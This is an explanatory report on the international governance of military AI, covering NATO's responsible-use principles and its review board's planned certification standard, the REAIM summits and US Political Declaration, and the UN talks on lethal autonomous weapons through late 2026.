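# NATO's AI review board and the international rules for military AI

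## What does NATO's AI review board do, and what would its certification cover?

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB). The board is meant to turn the alliance's six principles for military AI into practical tools for project teams, mainly a standard for certifying AI and data projects. The principles are public, but NATO has published only a few sentences about the certification standard.

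Military uses of AI range from office work to combat. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, ranks these uses by their stakes. Office automation and training have low stakes, logistics and cybersecurity matter more to operations, and targeting, electronic warfare and combat alongside machines have the highest stakes. Much of the AI that NATO's own staff use is for lower-stakes work. For example, AI FELIX, a program that tags incoming documents and forwards them to the right office, cut processing time by 80%, according to Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same command, which develops NATO's future capabilities, is also working on an intelligence system that will recognise objects in imagery. This use is closer to combat because the objects it identifies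 can become targets.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions, such as checking what a target is. Commanders remain bound by these duties whatever software they use.

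Rules about military AI differ in how binding they are. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. A political declaration is a public promise, and a state that breaks it damages only its reputation. Examples include the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the documents of the REAIM summits on military AI. A technical standard is a written specification that is binding only when a law, a contract or an order from above requires people to follow it. NATO's principles are a political commitment. The certification standard would be binding through NATO's authority over its own staff.

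### The six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the six Principles of Responsible Use (PRUs) in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. They apply to every type of AI application and at every stage of its life. As NATO set them out, their substance is this:

- Lawfulness: development and use comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
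- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and responsibility clearly rests with a human being.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand an application to an appropriate degree and can review its sources, methods and procedures. NATO or a member state has ways to verify and validate it.
- Reliability: each application has a clearly defined use, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within that use for as long as it is in service.
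- Governability: people can interact with the system properly, notice unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off when it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data sets.

An analyst, a commander and a court would each want a different degree of explanation from the same program, and the principle does not specify whose need determines what is "appropriate". The PRUs also set no thresholds, even for reliability, where one might expect them. NATO presented them as a baseline for more detailed practices and noted that some Allies (the member states) already had principles of their own. The strategy does give NATO one concrete duty, which is to carry out a risk or impact assessment before it deploys an AI capability.

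### The board and its powers

In October 2022 the defence ministers endorsed the creation of the DARB to write the detailed practices, along with a plan for autonomous systems. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society and may work in any field from computer science to philosophy. When the board began work, its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics specialists. Allied Command Transformation and the NATO assistant secretary general responsible for innovation chair it jointly.

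NATO's summary of the board's founding (NATO, 2022) lists three aims: to build trust among the public, innovators and military users; to guide the adoption of responsible AI by translating the PRUs into usable standards; and to serve as a forum where Allies and NATO staff compare practices. To meet these aims, the board produces toolkits, guides their use within the NATO Enterprise (NATO's own commands, agencies and staffs, not national forces), and shares what it learns with Allies, who may use it at home if they wish.

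The DARB's founding summary gives it less authority than the name "review board" suggests. Allied Command Transformation describes it as a governance body that oversees responsible use, but the summary mentions no power to stop a project, inspect a national programme or penalise anyone. The summary does require that the board's outputs not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". It sets no minimum level of rigour, so the word "unnecessary" is the only protection for checks that are worth keeping.

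NATO has another reason for the light touch besides speed. Herzog and Kunertova, in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024), interviewed senior officials and read the PRUs and similar rules as soft norms that the alliance uses to tell private firms it is an ethical and trustworthy customer. NATO had struggled for credibility with these firms, and a demanding certificate might put them off again.

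### The certification standard, step by step

The certification standard is planned as a process standard, so it would cover how a team develops and manages a system but not how well the finished system performs. ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management, works the same way. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a factory controls and records its work, but not how long its products last.

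It makes practical sense for NATO to certify how a project is managed rather than how well its tool performs. A document tagger, a chatbot and a program that finds vehicles in photographs have no common measure of success, so one performance threshold could not cover them all. But all three projects can define a use, assess risks, test, keep records and name a responsible person. The drawback is that a carefully managed project can still produce a mediocre tool, and it would get the same certificate as a project that produced a good one.

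When the DARB met on 7 February 2023 to start work, NATO (2023) said the standard would apply to data exploitation as well as AI and would include quality controls. It would also turn the PRUs into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. NATO meant the standard to help industry as well as institutions across the alliance.

Leaders of AI and data projects within the NATO Enterprise are to assess their own adherence to the PRUs periodically. Once NATO has issued the standard, Enterprise bodies must also ensure compliance with it. Allies may choose whether to use the DARB's tools and recommended practices in their national work. The founding summary does not specify how often the self-assessments take place, which questions project leads answer or who reads the answers.

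The closest public guide to what such a self-assessment could look like is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in late 2024 that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of the toolkit and had mapped it to the PRUs. He told Breaking Defense that the NATO version is not public (*Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, 2024). *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) describes how the US original works. A team first goes through a risk guide, which treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences would be. The team then works through six classes of activity in sequence to identify problems. It writes each problem down as a "statement of concern" and tracks it through the system's life. Between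 phases, the team goes through "gates", which are lists of points to consider before moving on. The people who complete the assessment mostly belong to the project itself. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, lists programme managers, developers, buyers, lawyers and end users.

Public sources don't make clear whether the DARB built its certification standard on this toolkit, so the American version shows only the type of instrument.

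### A hypothetical image-analysis tool

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical, and its steps are inferences from the PRUs and the DARB's mandate. A NATO command adopts a program that searches satellite pictures for military vehicles and marks them for human analysts. In tests, it finds 92% of the vehicles in summer pictures and 61% in pictures with snow.

Before deployment, the command carries out the risk or impact assessment that the 2021 strategy promises. The project lead records that the tool will mark vehicles for analysts in certain regions and will have no role in choosing targets. The lead also names an officer responsible for the tool, records which pictures were used to train it, and makes sure that analysts can overrule its marks and that the command can switch it off. To test for bias, the team might check whether the tool mistakes civilian lorries common in one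 country for military ones.

A process standard would require the team to test the tool under the conditions in which the command will work, record weak results such as the 61 in snow, and act on them, perhaps by limiting the tool to snow-free pictures. The score itself would not fail the tool, but a team that never ran the winter test would be in breach, even if its program were better.

Half a year later the supplier replaces the underlying model, so the old test results no longer describe the program in use. The periodic self-assessment is useful here, but only if the lead admits the results are out of date and orders new tests.

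Suppose one Ally's army buys the same tool. The certification standard places no requirements on the army, but humanitarian law and national procurement rules still apply, and the Ally's government has made a political commitment to the PRUs. The army may use the DARB's toolkit or rely on a national process. The UK, for example, has its own policy, and its Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by its senior officers for responsible AI. The army also could not simply take over the command's certificate. If it wanted to use the tool's marks to direct artillery, that would be a different use, and the reliability principle ties testing to the use. An error that wastes a minute of an analyst's time could then kill civilians.

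In a joint operation, the army's marks appear on the command's screens, so the command depends on the army's tool but may know nothing about how it was tested. A common baseline is supposed to solve this problem.

### From the 2023 deadline to December 2026

NATO planned to complete the certification standard by the end of 2023. Pentagon slides from February 2024 listed a NATO version of the toolkit as already developed. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters dated 23 May 2024, described the DARB's work as translating the PRUs into standards, assessments and toolkits. Its list of milestones from 2021 to 2024 includes the board's creation but not a finished standard. This is weak evidence that the standard was unfinished, because the list covers broad policies and might have left out a technical document anyway.

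NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 in response to generative AI, which had spread widely since the first version. The revised strategy called for more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Testing sites linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, would support this system. DIANA's network had grown to 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024, though these serve many technologies. The strategy is tentative about certification, stating that NATO needs to better understand the available testers and certifying bodies and then develop a baseline recommendation of best practices.

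These plans fill a gap left by a process standard. The strategy calls for Allied facilities to be able to determine whether an application is safe to use and in line with the PRUs, which requires examining the application itself. In the hypothetical case, a test centre could run the application on the winter pictures instead of relying on the project lead's account.

As of December 2026, no public text of the certification standard or report of its use has turned up. The founding summary's phrase "once issued" dates from 2022, so it doesn't show where the work stands now. In *Encoded Bias*, a commentary for the NATO Association of Canada written after December 2025, McDermid says that NATO has yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation. McDermid also mentions a 2026 paper from NATO's research organisation that proposes a way to assess AI systems against the PRUs.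 An outside commentator could easily miss an internal document, so this isn't conclusive. The board itself remains in place. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November, still calls it the focal point for governing responsible AI.

Two related documents show that a method for applying the PRUs can be made public without giving away military secrets, though neither is the DARB's certification standard. In August 2025 NATO (2025) approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework, which defines measures such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness and aligns data management with the PRUs. The *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) describes how the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund backed by 24 Allies, assesses the strategic fit, technological importance, leadership, risks and PRU adherence of the companies it invests in, and reviews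 responsible use every year.

### How much self-assessment can prove

Project leads who assess their own projects have an obvious interest in passing, and the PRUs are worded loosely enough to help them do so. Without an outside auditor or published results, nobody else can tell a thorough assessment from a perfunctory one. The board's leadership adds to the concern, because Allied Command Transformation co-chairs the DARB and also builds many of the tools that NATO staff would be assessing, including AI FELIX. The review is therefore not independent in the sense an auditor would recognise, though the assessors may still be rigorous and builders do know their systems best.

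The NATO Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that connects command systems across the NATO Enterprise, reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system was extensively tested and that NATO's security board fully accredited it, which allows it to run on the classified network. Security accreditation concerns the protection of the network and its information, not compliance with the PRUs. The announcement mentions neither the PRUs nor the DARB. NATO may well have assessed the platform against the PRUs internally, as its own strategy requires, but the public has no way of knowing.

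NATO still has a serious case for a light and voluntary baseline. The alliance does not run its members' armies, so a burdensome standard would probably go unused outside the Enterprise. Allies also want to bring new technology into their forces quickly, within 24 months at most under a plan their leaders endorsed in 2025. Common procedures could bring large gains too. Johnson argued, according to Breaking Defense, that if one country certifies a model through a process aligned with another's, the second country may not have to repeat the work. Even a self-assessment has some value, because the team has to write down its intended use and test results, which a later investigator can check.

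Yet Johnson's argument depends on trust between the certifying country and the accepting one, and self-assessment alone does little to justify that trust. An army that accepts another's certificate needs to see the test records, or needs someone other than the developer to have run the tests. Allies could arrange this privately, through shared files and the test centres of the 2024 strategy, so interoperability does not require publication. But public trust, one of the DARB's declared aims, does require it. The objection seems right on this point, because citizens who can see neither the standard nor the results have to take NATO's word that a system meets the standard.

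The voluntary baseline also rests on the assumption that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States, which supplies many Allies' systems, will keep complying with the common principles. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, recounts that Europeans took this for granted, but argues that Washington has since abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in favour of speed. If that is right, a European army buying an American image-analysis tool has more reason than it had in 2021 to run the winter test itself.

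## What have the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration agreed, and who still backs them?

The US turn towards speed also matters outside NATO, because the United States had a large part in two wider efforts to set expectations for military AI. The Netherlands, with South Korea as its partner, began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first summit, the United States launched its own initiative, the Political Declaration. Both produced political promises without legal force, and the United States has since stepped back from both.

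### The Hague, 2023

REAIM grew out of a demand for stricter rules than it produced. In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to work on a treaty about autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Governments at The Hague in February 2023 instead endorsed a non-binding Call to Action that does not mention autonomous weapons.

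The REAIM Call to Action (2023) has 25 points, most of which record what its supporters recognise or affirm. The supporters promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions that involve AI, and they stress safeguards and human oversight. They also warn that an army can lose a military advantage by adopting AI too late, or cause harm by adopting it too early, without enough testing. Only two points are direct invitations to states, one to learn about military AI through research and training and to share good practice, and the other to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. A government that already had a military AI strategy could sign without doing much new.

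About 60 states signed, including the United States and China. DutchNews reported 60, while *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, gives more than 50. Courthouse News reported on the closing day that twenty other states at the summit had not signed, for reasons that were unclear. Neither the United States nor China gave up much by signing, since the text sets no limit on any particular system and has no clause on nuclear weapons.

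### Seoul, 2024

The second summit, in September 2024, produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action. Sixty-three states endorsed it, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The Blueprint of REAIM (2024) is more specific than the Call to Action. It lists AI-enabled weapons, systems that support combat decisions, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare as the uses that most deserve policymakers' attention. Endorsers accept that responsibility can never pass to a machine, that humans must keep appropriate judgement and control over the use of force, and that people who rely on a system's outputs should be able to understand and trace them. But they commit only to further discussion of testing and national oversight. Just Security's *The Third Summit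 on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the document as "light on how to operationalize" its actions.

China took part in the summit but declined to endorse the Blueprint, as did India and Israel. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the Blueprint. The clause repeats, nearly word for word, a sentence from the first version of the US Political Declaration, but the Seoul drafters added a proviso about the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

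### A Coruña, 2026

No state had offered to host a third summit by the end of 2024. The organisers then planned one for September 2025 but postponed it (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). The summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported more than 1,500 registered participants (*Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026).

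This time the organisers wanted a text about putting principles into practice. The resulting Pathways to Action, the latest document from REAIM, has 28 paragraphs. On four subjects that matter for any certification scheme, it invites states to do the following:

- Testing: promote robust testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and write them into doctrine and procurement. Where appropriate, this includes certification against requirements in proportion to a system's benefits and risks. States should also tie each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it.
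- Risk assessment: "consider" assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment as the system, its surroundings and the threats change.
- Human responsibility: make sure that states and individuals answer for decisions, including failures to act. Decision-support systems should support human judgement without replacing it, and clear chains of command should show who was responsible.
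- National oversight: share information on policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment. This is voluntary and applies "where consistent with national security".

If the hypothetical army wanted to use its image-analysis tool to direct artillery, the Pathways would call for new tests, as would NATO's reliability principle. The Pathways also call for audit trails and a way to report incidents. But the army's government could decide that sharing any of this with other states would harm national security.

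The Pathways also encourage each state to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. They warn in one paragraph that fast advances, possibly up to artificial superintelligence, could outpace the methods for checking systems.

The 2026 document omits the nuclear clause from Seoul. RSIS finds this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. China still did not endorse the document, so its objection to the clause at Seoul cannot be the only reason.

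### Who endorsed the Pathways

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed the declaration when the summit closed. RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, put the number at 45 by 6 July. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also had 45 names in July, and no later version has turned up. Even with the late endorsements, the total is lower than at the earlier summits.

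Neither the United States nor China is on the list. China endorsed the 2023 text, although Waldersee's report implies otherwise, so the Pathways are the first REAIM document that neither power has endorsed. Waldersee gives no official reason from either government. The American absence fits a wider change of policy, which includes a vote in October 2025 against a UN resolution on military AI. The US government argued then that the resolution could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology and over American forces. There is no comparable statement from China.

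Other states had their own reasons to hesitate. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments wary of joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that its adversaries will not accept them. RSIS also points to the delay, which made the process lose momentum, and to European alarm at the time over a possible American annexation of Greenland.

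Of the 45 countries on the Spanish list, 24 are NATO Allies. The eight Allies missing are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia and may not want to limit themselves while it arms, although Finland and Norway also border Russia and both endorsed.

Public sources give no reason for any of the seven European absences, but some evidence suggests they don't reflect hostility to rules. Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023. Montenegro and North Macedonia also joined a September 2025 statement, listed by Bruun and colleagues, that called for negotiations on a new instrument on autonomous weapons. Some states could be missing simply because a ministry never got round to signing, since ten states signed only after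 the summit had ended.

### The Political Declaration and its revision

The United States launched its declaration at The Hague on 16 February 2023. Few states endorsed the first version, so Washington released a revised one that November to broaden support. According to Palayer and Bruun, one of the main changes was to drop the clause on human control over nuclear weapons, because some states thought that endorsing it would legitimise those weapons. The clause came back at Seoul with a proviso about a world free of nuclear weapons, which was probably an attempt to address that concern. China's concern at Seoul was different.

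Other changes drew less notice. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the guidelines of February 2023, and a comparison with the November text brings out several cuts:

- States were to adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI. The later measure leaves out "publish", although endorsers still promise to release "appropriate information" about what they do.
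- Personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase about human judgement is gone.
- Methods and data were to be auditable. They now have to be auditable only by a state's own defence personnel.
- Discussions among endorsers were to cover exports of military AI. The later text does not mention exports.

The revision also added some protections. Under it, states should train users to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking, and consider how AI could help protect civilians.

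The current text, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contains ten measures and six commitments. The measures include legal reviews, steps against unintended bias, and oversight of high-consequence systems by senior officials. Each system should have a well-defined use and be rigorously tested for that use throughout its life. States should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off. Endorsers commit to carrying out the measures, declaring their support publicly, continuing to talk to one another and bringing in more states.

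Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped to develop the declaration, stress in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that it adds no duties under international law. The declaration covers everything from weapons to payroll software. They also confirm that states do not have to make their systems auditable by anyone outside their own defence establishments.

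Support grew quickly after the revision. Steene and Jenks report 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. On 13 November the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that the United States had joined 45 other states to start implementing the declaration. The group included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Within about a week the total was 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, from the Pentagon's news service. Palayer and Bruun put it at 58 by the end of 2024.

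The declaration's endorsers held their first plenary meeting in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. By then they numbered 54, and the meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The assurance group would cover testing, safeguards against errors and human override. The accountability group would cover training and auditable documentation, and the oversight group would cover legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. The groups were supposed to exchange technical knowledge and develop standards, which could have given the declaration the detail it lacks.

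### What happened after January 2025

Work on the declaration halted when the US administration changed in 2025. Just Security wrote in February 2026 that the process had "stopped", and Harjani described a pause in all efforts to advance the declaration. A second Just Security article, *AI in the Military Domain*, said in July 2026 that the United States had suspended its efforts. None of these accounts cites an official announcement, gives a more exact date, or reports that Washington withdrew its endorsement.

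The declaration still exists, and the states that endorsed it are still politically committed to its ten measures, but they have lost the country that convened them. The other four chairs could in principle carry on without the United States, but there is no public sign that they have. Just Security suggested before A Coruña that REAIM could take over the practical work, and the Pathways cover many of the same topics. The groups' detailed technical exchange has no obvious successor yet.

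### Loose promises and the case for them

Critics complain that these texts don't firmly define "responsible" and that nobody enforces them. Courthouse News pointed out in 2023 that the Call to Action fell short of the restrictions on other weapons. The later documents list what responsible use involves, but they leave the hard judgements to each state. Six of the ten measures in the Political Declaration contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". None of the texts creates an inspector, a common reporting format or a penalty. An army could skip the winter test of its image-analysis tool, call the remaining tests appropriate, and still count as an endorser in good standing.

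Steene and Jenks reasonably defend the wording on the grounds that testing should be stricter where failure would do more damage. Their argument justifies a flexible standard, but not the separate choice to let every state judge its own compliance in private.

The stronger defence is that loose promises brought in states that would have refused a treaty. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, conceded that the declaration was neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, and called it "a blueprint for a growing consensus". Just Security observes that states with strong militaries and advanced AI tend to be cautious about new law or opposed to it. In the 2024 UN talks, for example, Britain opposed categorical limits on where autonomous weapons may operate and whether they may target people, yet it co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the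 Pathways. The United States and China both signed the same REAIM document in 2023, and it is hard to imagine either joining a treaty on military AI that year.

That defence has weakened since. The two largest powers left with few consequences because nothing bound them. Afina's remark suggests that support also shrinks when the promises become more concrete, which would make it harder to turn these texts gradually into something firmer. The numbers only partly fit this pattern, because the Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action and drew at least as many states. Support dropped in 2026, after the United States changed course and quarrelled with Europe, so the more demanding text is probably only part of the reason.

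### Russia's complaint and the Nairobi summit

Because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it to REAIM. Just Security reports that at UN discussions in Geneva in June 2026, Russia called the process "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. In 2024 it had made a similar point about a UN resolution that grew out of the summits, and also objected to unclear terms.

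Russia is right that REAIM shut it out, and that REAIM therefore cannot claim to speak for all states. Its description of REAIM as "narrow" is less fair, since 85 states attended the summit and the previous one included China, India and Israel. Russia also wants any future dialogue to work by consensus, which would let it block whatever it disliked. Still, its exclusion is a drawback, because Russia is fighting a war in which both sides have reason to use AI, and its neighbours know that its army has made none of these promises.

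In February 2026 RSIS was unsure whether there would be another summit, but on 19 June Kenya announced that it would host the fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. It will be the first in Africa, according to Kenya's Ministry of Defence in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). A notice headed *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit* indicates that the ministry was preparing for it in October. Kenya helped to host the Seoul summit and has held two regional consultations, the second with 17 African countries. Only four African states are on the Spanish list (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), so holding the summit in Kenya could widen support in Africa.

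Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would focus on turning commitments into action, particularly through stronger institutions and trained people. Harjani would go further and stop making another outcome document the main goal. He proposes working groups that write guidelines on specific issues, an idea he takes from the Political Declaration, along with a permanent forum for companies and more regional training. Working groups could start without American or Chinese signatures, and states could judge them by whether their guidelines helped project teams.

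## Where do the UN talks stand, and how do NATO and its members fit in?

Unlike REAIM, the United Nations talks include Russia. They run on two tracks. In Geneva, states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. These talks could end in a treaty. At the General Assembly, states discuss AI in the military domain, which covers every military use from logistics to targeting. That track has so far produced two resolutions and one round of informal exchanges. Only states can vote on either track, so NATO's members speak for themselves, and they disagree with one another.

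### A convention that works by consensus

The LAWS talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, with limits on particular weapons set out in separate protocols that bind only the states that join them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of an early ban, because it outlawed them before armies had used them. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The most recent protocol is from 2003.

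The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that this pushes any deal towards weak terms that every party can accept.

Consensus also shapes the drafting. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on LAWS since 2016. Its December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) came with the condition that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. Even in the last week, a state could therefore reopen a paragraph that had looked settled for months. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a text that most countries at the meeting supported (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

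Many military powers want to keep the LAWS talks in the CCW because they can block unwelcome results there, as Just Security explains, while a majority can outvote them in the General Assembly. States that want a treaty also have a reason to stay in the CCW. Singapore argued in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states most able to build these weapons joined it.

### The 2019 principles and the 2026 elements

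In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on LAWS. Some affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any future LAWS, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to address them. Others cover human responsibility for the use of weapons, legal reviews of new weapons and risk assessment during development. None of them defines or bans LAWS.

In 2023, the parties gave the GGE a more ambitious task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding text. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

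The report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack targets, with potentially deadly effect, without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained on the last day that a system should be judged by its capability, not by the purpose its makers had in mind, and that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

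Under the description, the hypothetical image-analysis tool is not a LAWS as long as it only marks vehicles for analysts. An armed drone with the same software would not be one either if it could only strike a column that an officer had picked, at a time the officer had set. It would be a LAWS if it could search a valley and attack whichever military vehicles it found, even if an officer had chosen the valley and the type of target.

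The report then lists measures to help states comply with humanitarian law. Armies should use LAWS under a responsible chain of human command, and responsibility can't pass to a machine. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. In the drone example, an officer might limit the search to one valley for 40 minutes, but the report leaves the actual limits to each state.

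### Which weapons to ban and which to restrict

Many states want a two-tier approach, which would ban some LAWS outright and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, proposed a version in a working paper for the GGE's final session (ICRC, 2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a bridge that becomes a target because troops are crossing it would not. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict.

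Three days before the GGE finished, Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations in a statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The following week, delegates met to prepare the CCW's next big conference and disagreed about whether the final report kept that structure, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France and Spain found both prohibitions and regulations in the report. Cuba thought they were gone, and Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had become weaker.

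The ICRC's assessment helps explain the disagreement. In its view, the report restates general rules of humanitarian law without turning them into specific guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. The report therefore includes a tier for prohibitions but adds no new ban.

Several safeguards also disappeared from the report. Norway regretted that the text did not reflect the importance of keeping LAWS reliable, predictable, and adequately explainable and traceable, or require a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland objected to the loss of legal reviews after a system is modified. Austria blamed last-minute changes on a few delegations it did not name, and Le Poidevin's report does not specify which deletions Washington or Moscow wanted.

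The deletions matter for NATO because two of its six PRUs are "reliability" and "explainability and traceability". The Allies have promised one another more on these points than the CCW parties could agree on. The report also would not clearly require a second legal review of the drone if its supplier replaced the underlying model. The United States told the September meeting that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modified systems.

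### The November 2026 mandate

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so the 163 votes are not a count of states that want a treaty.

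*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives a lower figure, dating from halfway through the CCW's review conference in November. The campaign also counts 130 states in favour worldwide, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Both figures are the campaign's tallies of government statements, and no state voted on a treaty.

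The review conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Three proposals for the GGE's next mandate circulated beforehand: one from a group of seven states, one from the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, and one from the United States. The table compares them with the mandate the conference adopted, using details from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold.

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
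|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal force open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Under the adopted mandate, the GGE is to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument that spells out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". The group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The GGE will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 and report to the parties in 2028.

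The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The GGE has made some progress, since its task is now to write the instrument itself rather than just a list of elements. But a protocol is not much closer, because any party can still block that recommendation in 2028. The same conference failed to adopt its own agenda and rules of procedure.

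The United States had argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text can keep up with technology and needs no ratification. It added that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is less convincing because the first version of the American text would have come a year or more after either draft protocol, although ratification would also have delayed a protocol.

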